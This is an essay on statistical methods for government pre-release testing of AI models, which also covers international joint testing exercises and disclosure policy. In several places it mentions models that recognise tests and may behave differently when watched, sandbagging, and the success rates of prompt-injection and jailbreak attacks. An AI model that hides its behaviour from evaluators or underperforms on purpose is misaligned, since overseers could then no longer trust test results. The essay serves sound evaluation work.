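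An absence of bad behaviour is the weakest evidence. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts by Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 200 runs but voices suspicion of a test in 192. Only the other eight runs can show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and it may have had unvoiced suspicions in some of those. Even if it had none, a model that misbehaves 20% of the time when unsuspecting would have a 0.8^8, or about 17%, chance of behaving well in all eight.

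The assessor can report that it saw no harmful actions in 200 runs and that the model suspected a test in at least 192 of them, but not that the model is safe to leave unsupervised. A government that needs that assurance has to ask for restrictions on what the released model can access and monitoring of what it does with that access.

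## Calculating uncertainty and setting thresholds

Even if a model does its best and nobody finds any cheating, its score would change somewhat if the assessor repeated the test. Suppose a method calls for a delay when a model can solve half of a class of cyber tasks, and the model solves 45% of the 150 tasks it gets. Whether that is reassuring depends on how far the score could have moved by chance. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless they come from a named source.)

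### Where chance enters a score

The assessor drew these 150 tasks from a larger pool, and another draw might have been easier. The model may also solve a task in one run and fail it in the next with identical settings. If an AI grader marks the answers, a different grader might mark some of them differently.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how the first two sources combine. If the assessor runs each of n tasks K times and averages the results, then:

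variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ K) ÷ n

Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of solving a task is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12, and the variance within a task averages 1/6. Two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but further runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. Beyond about four runs, the assessor gains more from new tasks. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make a model's answers more uniform, because this also changes the behaviour under test.

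Differences between graders can add more uncertainty than either. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI graders mark 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. In this test and another on political ideology, standard errors that ignored such differences were 53–70% too small.

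Adding tasks does not help with this, because a strict grader stays strict however many answers it marks. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about sample size. Messing estimated that using three graders and three wordings of the prompt would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one grader and one wording. A much larger design would reduce the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Grader strictness is largely not a problem for tasks that a program can score, such as capture-the-flag exercises.

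### Accuracy on these tasks or on tasks like them

A score of 45% could describe accuracy on the 150 tasks themselves or on the wider class they stand for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. The two can have the same estimate but very different uncertainty. In Miller's example, ten runs of each of 150 tasks give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.6 points for generalised accuracy. The second is larger because the tasks are themselves a sample of the wider class.

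A release decision nearly always needs generalised accuracy, since attackers won't restrict themselves to the assessor's tasks. An exception would be a test on every known flaw in one power company's software, where those particular flaws are the concern. Even generalised accuracy covers only tasks of the same kind as those tested, so it does not show that simulated networks resemble real hospital networks.

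Keller and colleagues estimate it with a generalised linear mixed model, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version of such a model:

log-odds of success = the AI model's general level − the task's difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. If an AI model's level is 0.5, it has a 62% chance of solving a task of average difficulty (zero) and a 27% chance of solving one of difficulty 1.5. The analyst estimates a level for each AI model but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Averaging the chance of success over that curve gives generalised accuracy. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* gives a similar reason for using mixed models in defence testing, where a few days of trials have to support claims about performance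 on other days.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 frontier models and three test sets: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report* explains that the mixed model gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from plain averages, but with narrower intervals. The mixed model also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the AI models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for them. The AI models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, but their results on individual questions varied less from run to run in the table task.

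The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as task difficulties roughly following the assumed curve. A government method could therefore use the plain average for its threshold, because a developer may contest that result, and use the mixed model to find unusual tasks. If the two disagree noticeably, evaluators should examine the data before relying on either.

### Standard errors and related tasks

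The standard error of a proportion p from n independent tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 45% on 150 tasks, it is √(0.45 × 0.55/150), or 4.1 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 37% to 53%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method usually makes intervals too narrow with fewer than a few hundred tasks, and recommends Bayesian and other alternatives that are just as easy to run.

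The formula also assumes that the results are unrelated, which is badly wrong for the hospital test. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts on each of ten simulated networks and succeeds in 110 of the 200. The formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points. But the successes per network are 19, 18, 17, 16, 13, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2, so the result depends heavily on which ten networks the assessor built. The assessor should instead divide the standard deviation of the ten success rates (32 points) by √10, which gives a standard error of about 10 points. With so few networks, the 95% interval runs from roughly 32% to 78%. The assessor would need more networks to narrow it much, because more attempts on the same ten would barely help.

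Miller gives a general correction for tasks in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. For every pair of tasks in the same group, it multiplies the two tasks' deviations from the average score. It then sums these products, divides by n², and adds the result to the squared standard error. If a model tends to pass or fail the tasks in a group together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows, as it did on one reading test, where it tripled. A mixed model can also account for related tasks by giving them a shared baseline difficulty, as *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) does for maths questions built from the same template.

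### Comparing two models on the same tasks

An assessor often needs to know whether a new model is more capable than the best one already on sale. Suppose the new model solves 93 of 150 tasks (62%) and the old one solves 83 (55%). The standard errors of these scores are 4.0 and 4.1 points. If the results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.0² + 4.1²), or about 5.7 points, so a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance.

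But both models attempted the same tasks, and they tend to find the same ones hard. With a correlation of 0.6 between their results, the standard error of the difference is:

√(4.0² + 4.1² − 2 × 0.6 × 4.0 × 4.1) ≈ 3.6 points

Comparing the two models task by task gives a much more informative interval without extra testing. Both models solved 73 tasks and both failed 47, so those 120 tasks don't help determine which is better. The new model alone solved 20 of the other 30, and the old model alone solved 10. The 95% interval for the gap in success rates runs from just below zero to about 14 percentage points, compared with −4 to 18 for the unpaired interval. The paired interval still includes zero, so the result isn't conclusive.

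Repeated runs help even more when the assessor pairs two models' results task by task. Wang (2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that variation between runs was typically larger than the variation between tasks that remained after pairing. On a coding benchmark of 164 tasks, an unpaired comparison of single runs needed a gap of 11 points for statistical significance. A paired comparison needed 8 points, and one that also averaged many runs needed 2 to 4.

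With several models, some gaps will look significant by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the usual 5% level. In 19% of simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ. Dividing the 5% by the number of pairs, known as the Bonferroni correction, brought this down to 4%. In a comparison of six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it. (Comparing scores from different versions of a test set also requires anchor tasks.)

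### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose testers attack a model's safeguards 300 times and every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of succeeding, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. The standard error formula is unsuitable here because it gives zero, which would mean certainty.

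The shortcut is 3/n, the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence it becomes about 4.6/n, or 1.5% here. Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. An assessor should likewise ask whether the grader would have detected a successful attack.

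A 1% success rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who can keep trying, because 200 independent attempts would give them an 87% chance of at least one success.

Attempts are rarely independent, however. VentureBeat reported results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, against Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance within 200 attempts was 57.1%. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, 25 would have been enough to succeed at least once more than 99% of the time, so the attacks probably worked quickly on some targets and almost never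 on others.

If the 300 failures came from ten slight variations on each of 30 ideas, they may be worth little more than 30 independent attempts, which would raise the rule-of-three upper bound on the success rate from 1% to about 10%. A persistent attacker also learns from each refusal and changes approach, so later attempts may be more dangerous than earlier ones. Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed injection attempts in one case gave no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker, although the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%.

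The report should state how many distinct strategies the testers tried and that the bound applies only to attackers like those testers. Testers should also be free to adapt during the test, and the assessor should report how success grows with the number of attempts.

### Turning a threshold into a decision

The model in the first example scored 45%, below the threshold of 50%. On the score alone it passes. But the one-sided 95% upper bound is 45 + 1.645 × 4.1, or about 52%, so the data are compatible with a true rate above the threshold. (The multiplier is 1.645 because only errors in one direction matter here.)

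The method has to say which of these figures counts. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, start from the assumption that a model's failure rate is too high and certify the model only if the data contradict this. The same logic suits a capability threshold, where the assessor would assume that the model can reach the threshold until its upper bound falls below it. With 150 tasks and one attempt at each, that gives three outcomes:

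| Tasks solved | Position of the 95% bounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 65 or fewer (up to 43%) | Upper bound below 50% | Below the threshold |
| 66 to 84 | 50% lies between the bounds | Unresolved, so the assessor runs more tasks |
| 85 or more (from 57%) | Lower bound above 50% | Above the threshold |

If testing time runs out while a result is unresolved, the rule should be to treat the model as above the threshold, because otherwise a developer could benefit from a short or slow test. Who then acts, and how, is a separate question. The uncertainty bounds account only for chance variation, not for a weak harness, sandbagging or differences between assessors.

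The grader's errors also affect the pass threshold. Suppose a method tolerates harmful answers to at most 10% of requests, and the AI grader catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 5% of harmless ones. If exactly 10% of a model's answers were harmful, the grader would flag 0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.10, or 13.5% of them all. Feng and colleagues then subtract an allowance for chance, which includes the uncertainty in the grader's error rates. If the grader marks 2,000 answers and experts have checked it on 20 harmful and 180 harmless ones, the allowance is 2.9 points, so the model passes only if the grader flags fewer than 10.6% of its answers. Most of the allowance comes from the small expert sample, so paying experts to mark more answers would reduce it more than having the AI grader mark thousands more.

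### False alarms and misses

If a test misses a model that is over the threshold, thousands of people may gain access to a dangerous tool, and if the model is open-weight, nobody can undo the release. A false alarm delays a useful model that isn't over the threshold, which costs the developer revenue and keeps the model from customers, including those who would use it for defence. If false alarms are common, officials may also start to ignore them.

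The 95% level is a convention, but using it implies a judgment about how much worse a miss (releasing a model that is over the threshold) is than a false alarm (delaying one that is under it). If a miss is R times as bad, a delay is worthwhile when the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 1/(1 + R). For R = 19 this is 5%, which roughly matches a 95% bound if the assessor had no strong expectation beforehand. A government that thinks a miss is 99 times as bad should use a 99% bound. Debating R openly would be more honest than adopting 95% out of habit.

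False alarms also accumulate across tests. If each of eight independent tests wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, 57% of harmless models will fail at least one. The assessor can reduce this rate by testing more thoroughly where a first result is unresolved. Loosening every threshold would also reduce it, but more harmful models would pass.

### How many tasks

The number of tasks depends mainly on how close to the threshold the assessor needs to tell models apart. For a threshold of 50% and a 95% upper bound, these are the numbers that give an assessor an 80% chance of correctly clearing a model, with one run per task:

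| Model's true success rate | Independent tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 45% | About 620 |
| 40% | About 150 |
| 30% | About 40 |

With 150 tasks, the test would clear a model whose true rate is 45% only about a third of the time. A pool of 400 secret tasks is smaller than the 620 needed, but repeated runs can make up part of the shortfall. In Miller's example, running each task four times reduces the standard error as much as doubling the number of tasks. Either change would lower the upper bound for a score of 45% to 49.7%, just under the threshold.

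For a paired comparison, Miller's formula for the number of tasks needed is n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/d², where V is the variance of the task-by-task difference and d is the smallest gap the assessor wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d. In Miller's example, detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 tasks. For the two models that scored 62% and 55%, detecting a true gap of 7 points would take about 310 tasks, twice as many as they attempted. An assessor that cannot run enough tasks should find out before testing starts, while it can still choose a different test or make a narrower claim.

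### Registering the rule before testing

Each choice in this section lets someone pick the answer they prefer. An official who wants the launch to go ahead could use the score of 45%, one who wants a delay could use the bound of 52%, and both could defend their choice afterwards. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues, who studied research that uses AI models to label text. They found that somebody acting in bad faith could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt.

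The British institute had adopted a form of preregistration by 2024, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now calls it best practice. But the Network's guidance contains no decision rule, so a shared method has to supply its own. For the cyber threshold, the registered text might say:

The assessor draws 150 tasks at random and runs each four times. It averages the four runs for each task, treats tasks on the same simulated network as one group, and calculates one-sided 97.5% upper and lower bounds. The model is below the threshold if the upper bound is below 50%, and above the threshold if the lower bound is above 50%. Otherwise, the assessor draws one more set of 150 tasks and recalculates the bounds using all 300. If the result is still unresolved, the model counts as above the threshold.

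The assessor uses the stricter 97.5% bounds because it may look at the data twice. An assessor that kept adding tasks and stopped as soon as the 95% upper bound fell below 50% would clear too many dangerous models. Splitting the 5% risk between two planned looks keeps the total within 5%. The assessor can still run unplanned analyses, as long as it labels them as such and does not use them to change the decision.

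### Reliability as a separate measure

An average also doesn't show how a model fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to treat reliability as an objective in its own right. It divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (how well the model predicts its own failures) and safety (how severe the failures are). The researchers recommend running each task several times, and used five runs themselves.

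*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026), the study behind the comment, measures consistency by taking a model's success rate p on each task, calculating (2p − 1)² and averaging over tasks. If two models both succeed 50% of the time, but one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other has an even chance on every task, their true consistencies are 1 and 0. Five runs per task are too few to measure this precisely, because the second model's measured consistency would average about 0.2 by luck alone.

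The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled faulty tools well but could still fail when the researchers reworded an instruction. The team used only two benchmarks, with a single harness for each, which is a narrow basis for claims about agents in general. For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds measures of whether they can recover from failures and whether people can keep them under control.

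How an assessor should treat reliability before release depends on the threat. Low consistency offers little protection against a gang that can retry, so the assessor should not lower a capability score because of it. Consistency matters more when a model will work unsupervised, because operators cannot easily guard against failures that occur on different tasks from run to run. The assessor should report the severity of failures separately. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. If an agent makes 99 harmless mistakes and deletes one hospital's records, the average severity is low, but the government needs to know about the deletion.

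## Getting the same result in different countries

Institutes in different countries might test the same model differently, for example with another harness, a lower token limit or a stricter grader. A confidence interval from one institute does not include this variation. Since 2024, members of the International Network have run three joint testing exercises that give some idea of how much these differences affect results.

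### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model, on public benchmarks including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams had the model reason step by step and put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Their scores still differed by up to 6.5 percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they let the model write.

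On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams wrote their prompts differently on purpose:

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
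| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |

The American and British teams' SQuAD2.0 scores were 9.4 points apart, although the teams gave uncertainties of only 0.3 and 0.4 points. Neither team had made a mistake, but the Americans had spent more time on the prompt. Debugging therefore could not have closed the gap, and only agreeing on elicitation before the test would have. The teams discussed preregistration as one remedy and also found it useful to report how scores varied across prompting strategies.

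These were easy tests on which frontier models already scored close to the maximum. The gaps could well be larger on long agent tasks, where a harness has many more settings.

### The languages exercise

For the second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, nine members tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The members translated about 700 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in every language, an AI grader marked the answers, and speakers of each language then marked them again.

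On average, human reviewers judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English. But the results depended heavily on whether an AI or a person graded the answers. The AI grader and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu.

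Japan's institute published a breakdown for 400 of its answers from one model. Its reviewers found 81 unacceptable, of which the AI grader had caught only 41. From the same transcripts, an institute that relied on the grader would have reported a failure rate of 10%, and one that used human reviewers would have reported 20%. Across languages, the grader's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The Japanese reviewers could see which model had written each answer and how the grader had marked it, so a blind review might have produced a somewhat different gap.

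Small translation errors also changed what the test measured. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy". In another prompt, the translator changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because it did not recognise the word as English.

Britain led the cyber part of the exercise. Testers ran Cybench's 40 tasks ten times each in English and Korean, and a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts ten times. This time the members agreed on prompts beforehand and used one software framework, Inspect. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the review faster than in the pilot.

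### The agents exercise

Nine members took part in the third exercise, in July 2025; the United States did not. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods rather than to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of two models behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller in 23%. Two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

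Some of the safe results were misleading. Canada's reviewers found that both models resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, but concluded that the models were less able to carry out the instructions in Farsi. Many of the translated tools also failed. An institute that tested only in Farsi might have credited the safeguards for the safe results.

In the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and access to a command line and Python. Then they changed one thing at a time:

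| Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Cybench instead of Intercode | Very large: from about 68% to 11% for Model E |
| Higher temperature | Model E got worse, Model F barely changed |
| Limit of 5 million tokens | Almost no extra successes |
| No command line, or no Python tool | Small drop, because the models found ways round it |
| Reworded prompts | No significant effect overall |

Several of these reassuring results probably no longer hold. The token limit made little difference to these models, but AISI has since found that newer ones perform better with much larger token budgets.

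The temperature result is more useful for repeating a test. In the detailed analysis, Model E is the one sensitive to temperature, although the closing summary swaps the two models. Seah and colleagues suspect that other sampling settings explain the difference, because Model F's settings excluded unlikely words and Model E's did not. Two institutes could therefore both record a temperature of 1.0 and still run different tests.

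Faults in the test environment also affected the results. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the models had to download a file that anyone could open in a browser but the test machine could not reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions named the wrong file, which caused four failures in ten. An institute with a different network configuration could have got a different score on the first task without knowing why.

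The pilot came closest to a true replication, because three institutes ran the same tests separately. In the two later exercises, members mostly divided up the work. None of the three exercises was a trial run of a pre-release assessment with secret tasks and a deadline.

### Measuring the disagreement

Laboratories that test materials and chemicals have long had to deal with colleagues who get different answers from the same sample. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, splits the variation into two parts:

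s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

The repeatability variance, s_r², describes how much results vary between runs in one laboratory. The between-laboratory variance, s_L², describes how much the laboratories' long-run averages differ. The sum of these two variances is the reproducibility variance, and its square root, s_R, is the standard deviation of single results from different laboratories.

Suppose three institutes test one model five times each and get average scores of 61%, 64% and 55%. Within each institute, the runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. (These numbers and those in the other worked examples below are invented.) The calculation has three steps:

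1. The average of the three scores is 60, so their variance is (1² + 4² + 5²)/2 = 21.
2. Some of this is luck in the runs. An average of five runs has a variance of 2²/5 = 0.8, which leaves s_L² = 21 − 0.8 = 20.2.
3. Adding the variance of a single run gives s_R² = 20.2 + 4 = 24.2, so s_R is about 4.9 points.

Differences between the institutes account for more than four fifths of the reproducibility variance, so more runs would hardly reduce it. Two single runs at the same institute should differ by less than about 5.5 points 95% of the time, but for two runs at different institutes that limit rises to almost 14 points.

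In the pilot, the standard deviation of the three GSM8K scores was 3.4 points before debugging and 0.9 after it. For SQuAD2.0, it was 4.7 points.

An institute can add the between-institute variance, s_L², to the square of its own standard error. In the earlier example with a cyber threshold of 50%, a model scored 45% with a standard error of 4.1 points, which put the upper bound at 52%. With the between-institute variance from this example, the standard error becomes √(4.1² + 20.2), or 6.1 points, and the upper bound rises to 55%.

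However, three institutes are too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of their averages runs from about 2 to 29 points. Studies under ISO 5725 commonly involve eight to fifteen laboratories, so at least eight of the Network's ten members would have to take part to match that.

### When two results count as the same

A written method has to state how far apart two results may be. With the variances above, the five-run averages of two institutes could differ by almost 13 points without being statistically inconsistent. Such a tolerance would be useless for a release decision, since one institute could score a model well below a threshold and the other well above it. If the institutes agreed on a harness and scoring rules, and this cut s_L to 2 points, their averages should rarely differ by more than 6 points. A 6-point tolerance seems a reasonable first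 target, though nobody has shown that institutes can meet it on agent tasks.

If the gap is larger than the tolerance, the institutes can look for the cause as the pilot did, starting with the easiest check. First, each scores the other's transcripts, which shows whether the graders differ. Next, each runs the other's harness on a few tasks. Finally, they check whether the developer gave them both the same version of the model. A third institute should lead the investigation, because the first two each have a result to defend.

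If two institutes get different scores on a capability test, they should not average them while they look for the cause. If one gets 64% and the other gets 55% because its harness is weaker, the model can still do what the first institute saw it do. The government should act on the higher score unless it turns out to come from cheating or a scoring error.

### Proficiency tests with a reference model

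Between full studies, laboratories use proficiency testing to check themselves. An organiser sends everyone the same sample, whose correct value it knows or has estimated, and compares their answers with it. The usual measure is:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / allowed standard deviation

A z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one below −3 or above 3 requires action, and anything in between is a warning. Suppose the assigned value is 60% and the allowed standard deviation is 1.5 points. An institute that got 61% has a z-score of 0.7, which is satisfactory. One that got 64% has a z-score of 2.7, which is a warning. One that got 55% has a z-score of −3.3 and must find out what went wrong before it assesses another model.

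For AI, the sample would be an open-weight reference model that every institute runs from identical files. The institutes can compare hashes to confirm that the files match. This removes one cause of disagreement, because no developer can change the model between tests.

The assigned value, against which each institute's result is compared, is difficult to set. Laboratories often use the average of all participants' results, but if every institute had the same weak harness, the average would be too low and they would all pass. The highest score that the organiser has verified after long and careful elicitation would be a better choice. The organiser could also train a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The organiser would then know that the model has the ability, and could check which institutes discover it.

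A reference model also goes out of date. Skill at eliciting the capabilities of a two-year-old open model is weak evidence of skill with a frontier model that works for days and detects signs that it is being tested, so the organiser should replace the reference model at least once a year. AI institutes do not yet seem to have a regular scheme of this kind, although they have gained most of the necessary experience from the joint exercises.

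### Recognising one another's certificates

National metrology institutes, which maintain each country's measurement standards, signed a mutual recognition arrangement in 1999. Each institute declares what it can measure and with what uncertainty. It must take part in comparisons with other institutes, run a quality system, and let experts from other countries review its claims. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures publishes the accepted claims in a database, and the other signatories recognise the institute's certificates for the measurements listed there.

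An entry for an AI institute might read, "success rate on simulated office networks, with a helpful-only version, to within 6 points". A developer could then take one test instead of ten, which would give it a reason to cooperate. A country without its own testers could rely on a partner's certificate and would know how much to trust it.

Two features of the metrology system don't carry over well to AI testing. A kilogram is the same every year, while cyber tests and the models they are used on change within months, so an institute's recognition would have to lapse quickly unless it passed a new comparison. Metrologists can also usually trace their results to agreed units, but AI institutes have no unit of hacking ability and can only show that their results agree with one another's.

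A government could recognise another country's measurement and still make its own decision. France, for example, could accept a British score of 55% but set its threshold at 40% because its hospitals have weaker defences. This should make recognition easier to negotiate, since no government would give up its right to decide.

### Secrecy, law and disappearing models

A foreign institute cannot repeat the classified American cyber test. The NSA could get around this by building an unclassified version, running both versions on several released models, and telling partners whether both rank the models in the same order. Partners could then repeat the unclassified version, but they would still have to trust the NSA to tell them if the rankings began to differ.

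Export rules can cut off access to the model itself, as they did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* later reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of early-access partners needed government approval, although the White House calls participation voluntary. A foreign institute may therefore need the US government's consent even if the developer is willing to give it access. An agreement between governments could name the institutes that keep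 access during a restriction, so that they don't have to negotiate in the middle of a test.

Countries also define harm differently. In the languages exercise, one prompt asked for copyrighted text, and a model that supplied it was supposed to fail. Canada's reviewers pointed out that the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada in 2016, so supplying the poem there was harmless. Institutes can avoid this problem by scoring in two stages. They first record what the model did, such as reproducing 40 lines of the poem. Institutes in every country should agree on this record. Each institute then applies its own country's law. A difference at the second stage is a legal disagreement and should not count as a failure to reproduce the result.

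If each institute tests only in its own language, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the language or the institute. All institutes should therefore run the same core tasks in one language and compare their results only on those tasks. For local use, native speakers can write additional tasks instead of translating them word for word.

Finally, the model may have changed or disappeared before anyone can repeat the test. How much a second institute can still check depends on what the first one and the developer have kept:

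| What is still available | What a second institute can check |
|---|---|
| Transcripts only | Whether the scoring was right and whether the model cheated |
| Transcripts, tasks and the exact model version | Whether the score repeats with the same setup |
| All of these, and time to build its own tasks and harness | Whether the conclusion holds up with a different method |

Even the first row is valuable, as the Japanese results show. To make the other rows possible, the developer should keep the tested version available to partner institutes for a fixed period, perhaps six months, even if it withdraws the model from public use.

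### Canada's case for selective disclosure

A second institute needs details of a test to repeat it, but some details are too sensitive to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes openness as the default, with a short list of exceptions. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose what the test is for, how they measured it, which model and settings they used, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. They may withhold dangerous datasets and attack methods, as well as test sets that developers could train on.

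The distinction between three audiences helps replication most. The public gets enough information to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as other members of the Network, can get more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may get detailed findings about weaknesses so they can fix them. If evaluators must withhold a dataset, the Canadian institute wants them to explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps to provide artificial examples.

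For the hospital test, a partner institute would get the simulated networks, the harness, the scorer and the transcripts. The developer would learn how far its model got, but would not get the networks. The public would read about the method and the score.

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with the Network, withhold others and judge the rest individually. This is a good basis for a shared method, but the decisions left to individual judgement are the hardest. Under time pressure, officials will probably withhold too much, since nobody blames them when withheld information prevents a replication. A method could counter this tendency by listing what partners receive automatically and requiring written reasons for each refusal. It should also let an institute withhold tasks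 from a partner whose government is in a dispute with the developer.

### The American request to test first

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a senior US official's explanation to Politico that the companies are American and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

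After the US government reversed its position, the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and published results in December. So the interruption ended in practice, at least for Anthropic. But it is unclear whether American agencies still see each model first, and the same office could repeat its request before the next launch.

A government may reasonably want to test a model first, so that it learns of any dangerous ability before copies of the model's access keys go abroad. But testing in sequence makes replication before release much harder. If each institute needs 20 business days, two in a row take eight weeks, and a developer racing its competitors is unlikely to wait that long. The second institute may also know the first one's result, and could stop looking once it gets a similar number.

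Both institutes should therefore test at the same time, without seeing each other's scores. Each would publish a hash of its results before they exchange them, so that neither could adjust its own afterwards. This would be harder for the developer, which would have to support two teams at once. If the United States insists on going first, a head start of a few days for a quick screen would address much of its security concern and still leave the British time to finish.

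### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wants agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its four principles cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The third is that "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

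The proposal contains little else on independent checks. It does not specify who appoints the experts, what access they get, whether they work before or after release, or what happens if they find a problem. Checking how a developer manages risks could mean testing its models, or reading its policies and interviewing its staff. The proposal also does not address whether one country would accept another's results.

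AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If these include a limit on how much results may differ between institutes, a comparison scheme and rules for sharing tasks, the Compact could become the political agreement that a recognition system needs.

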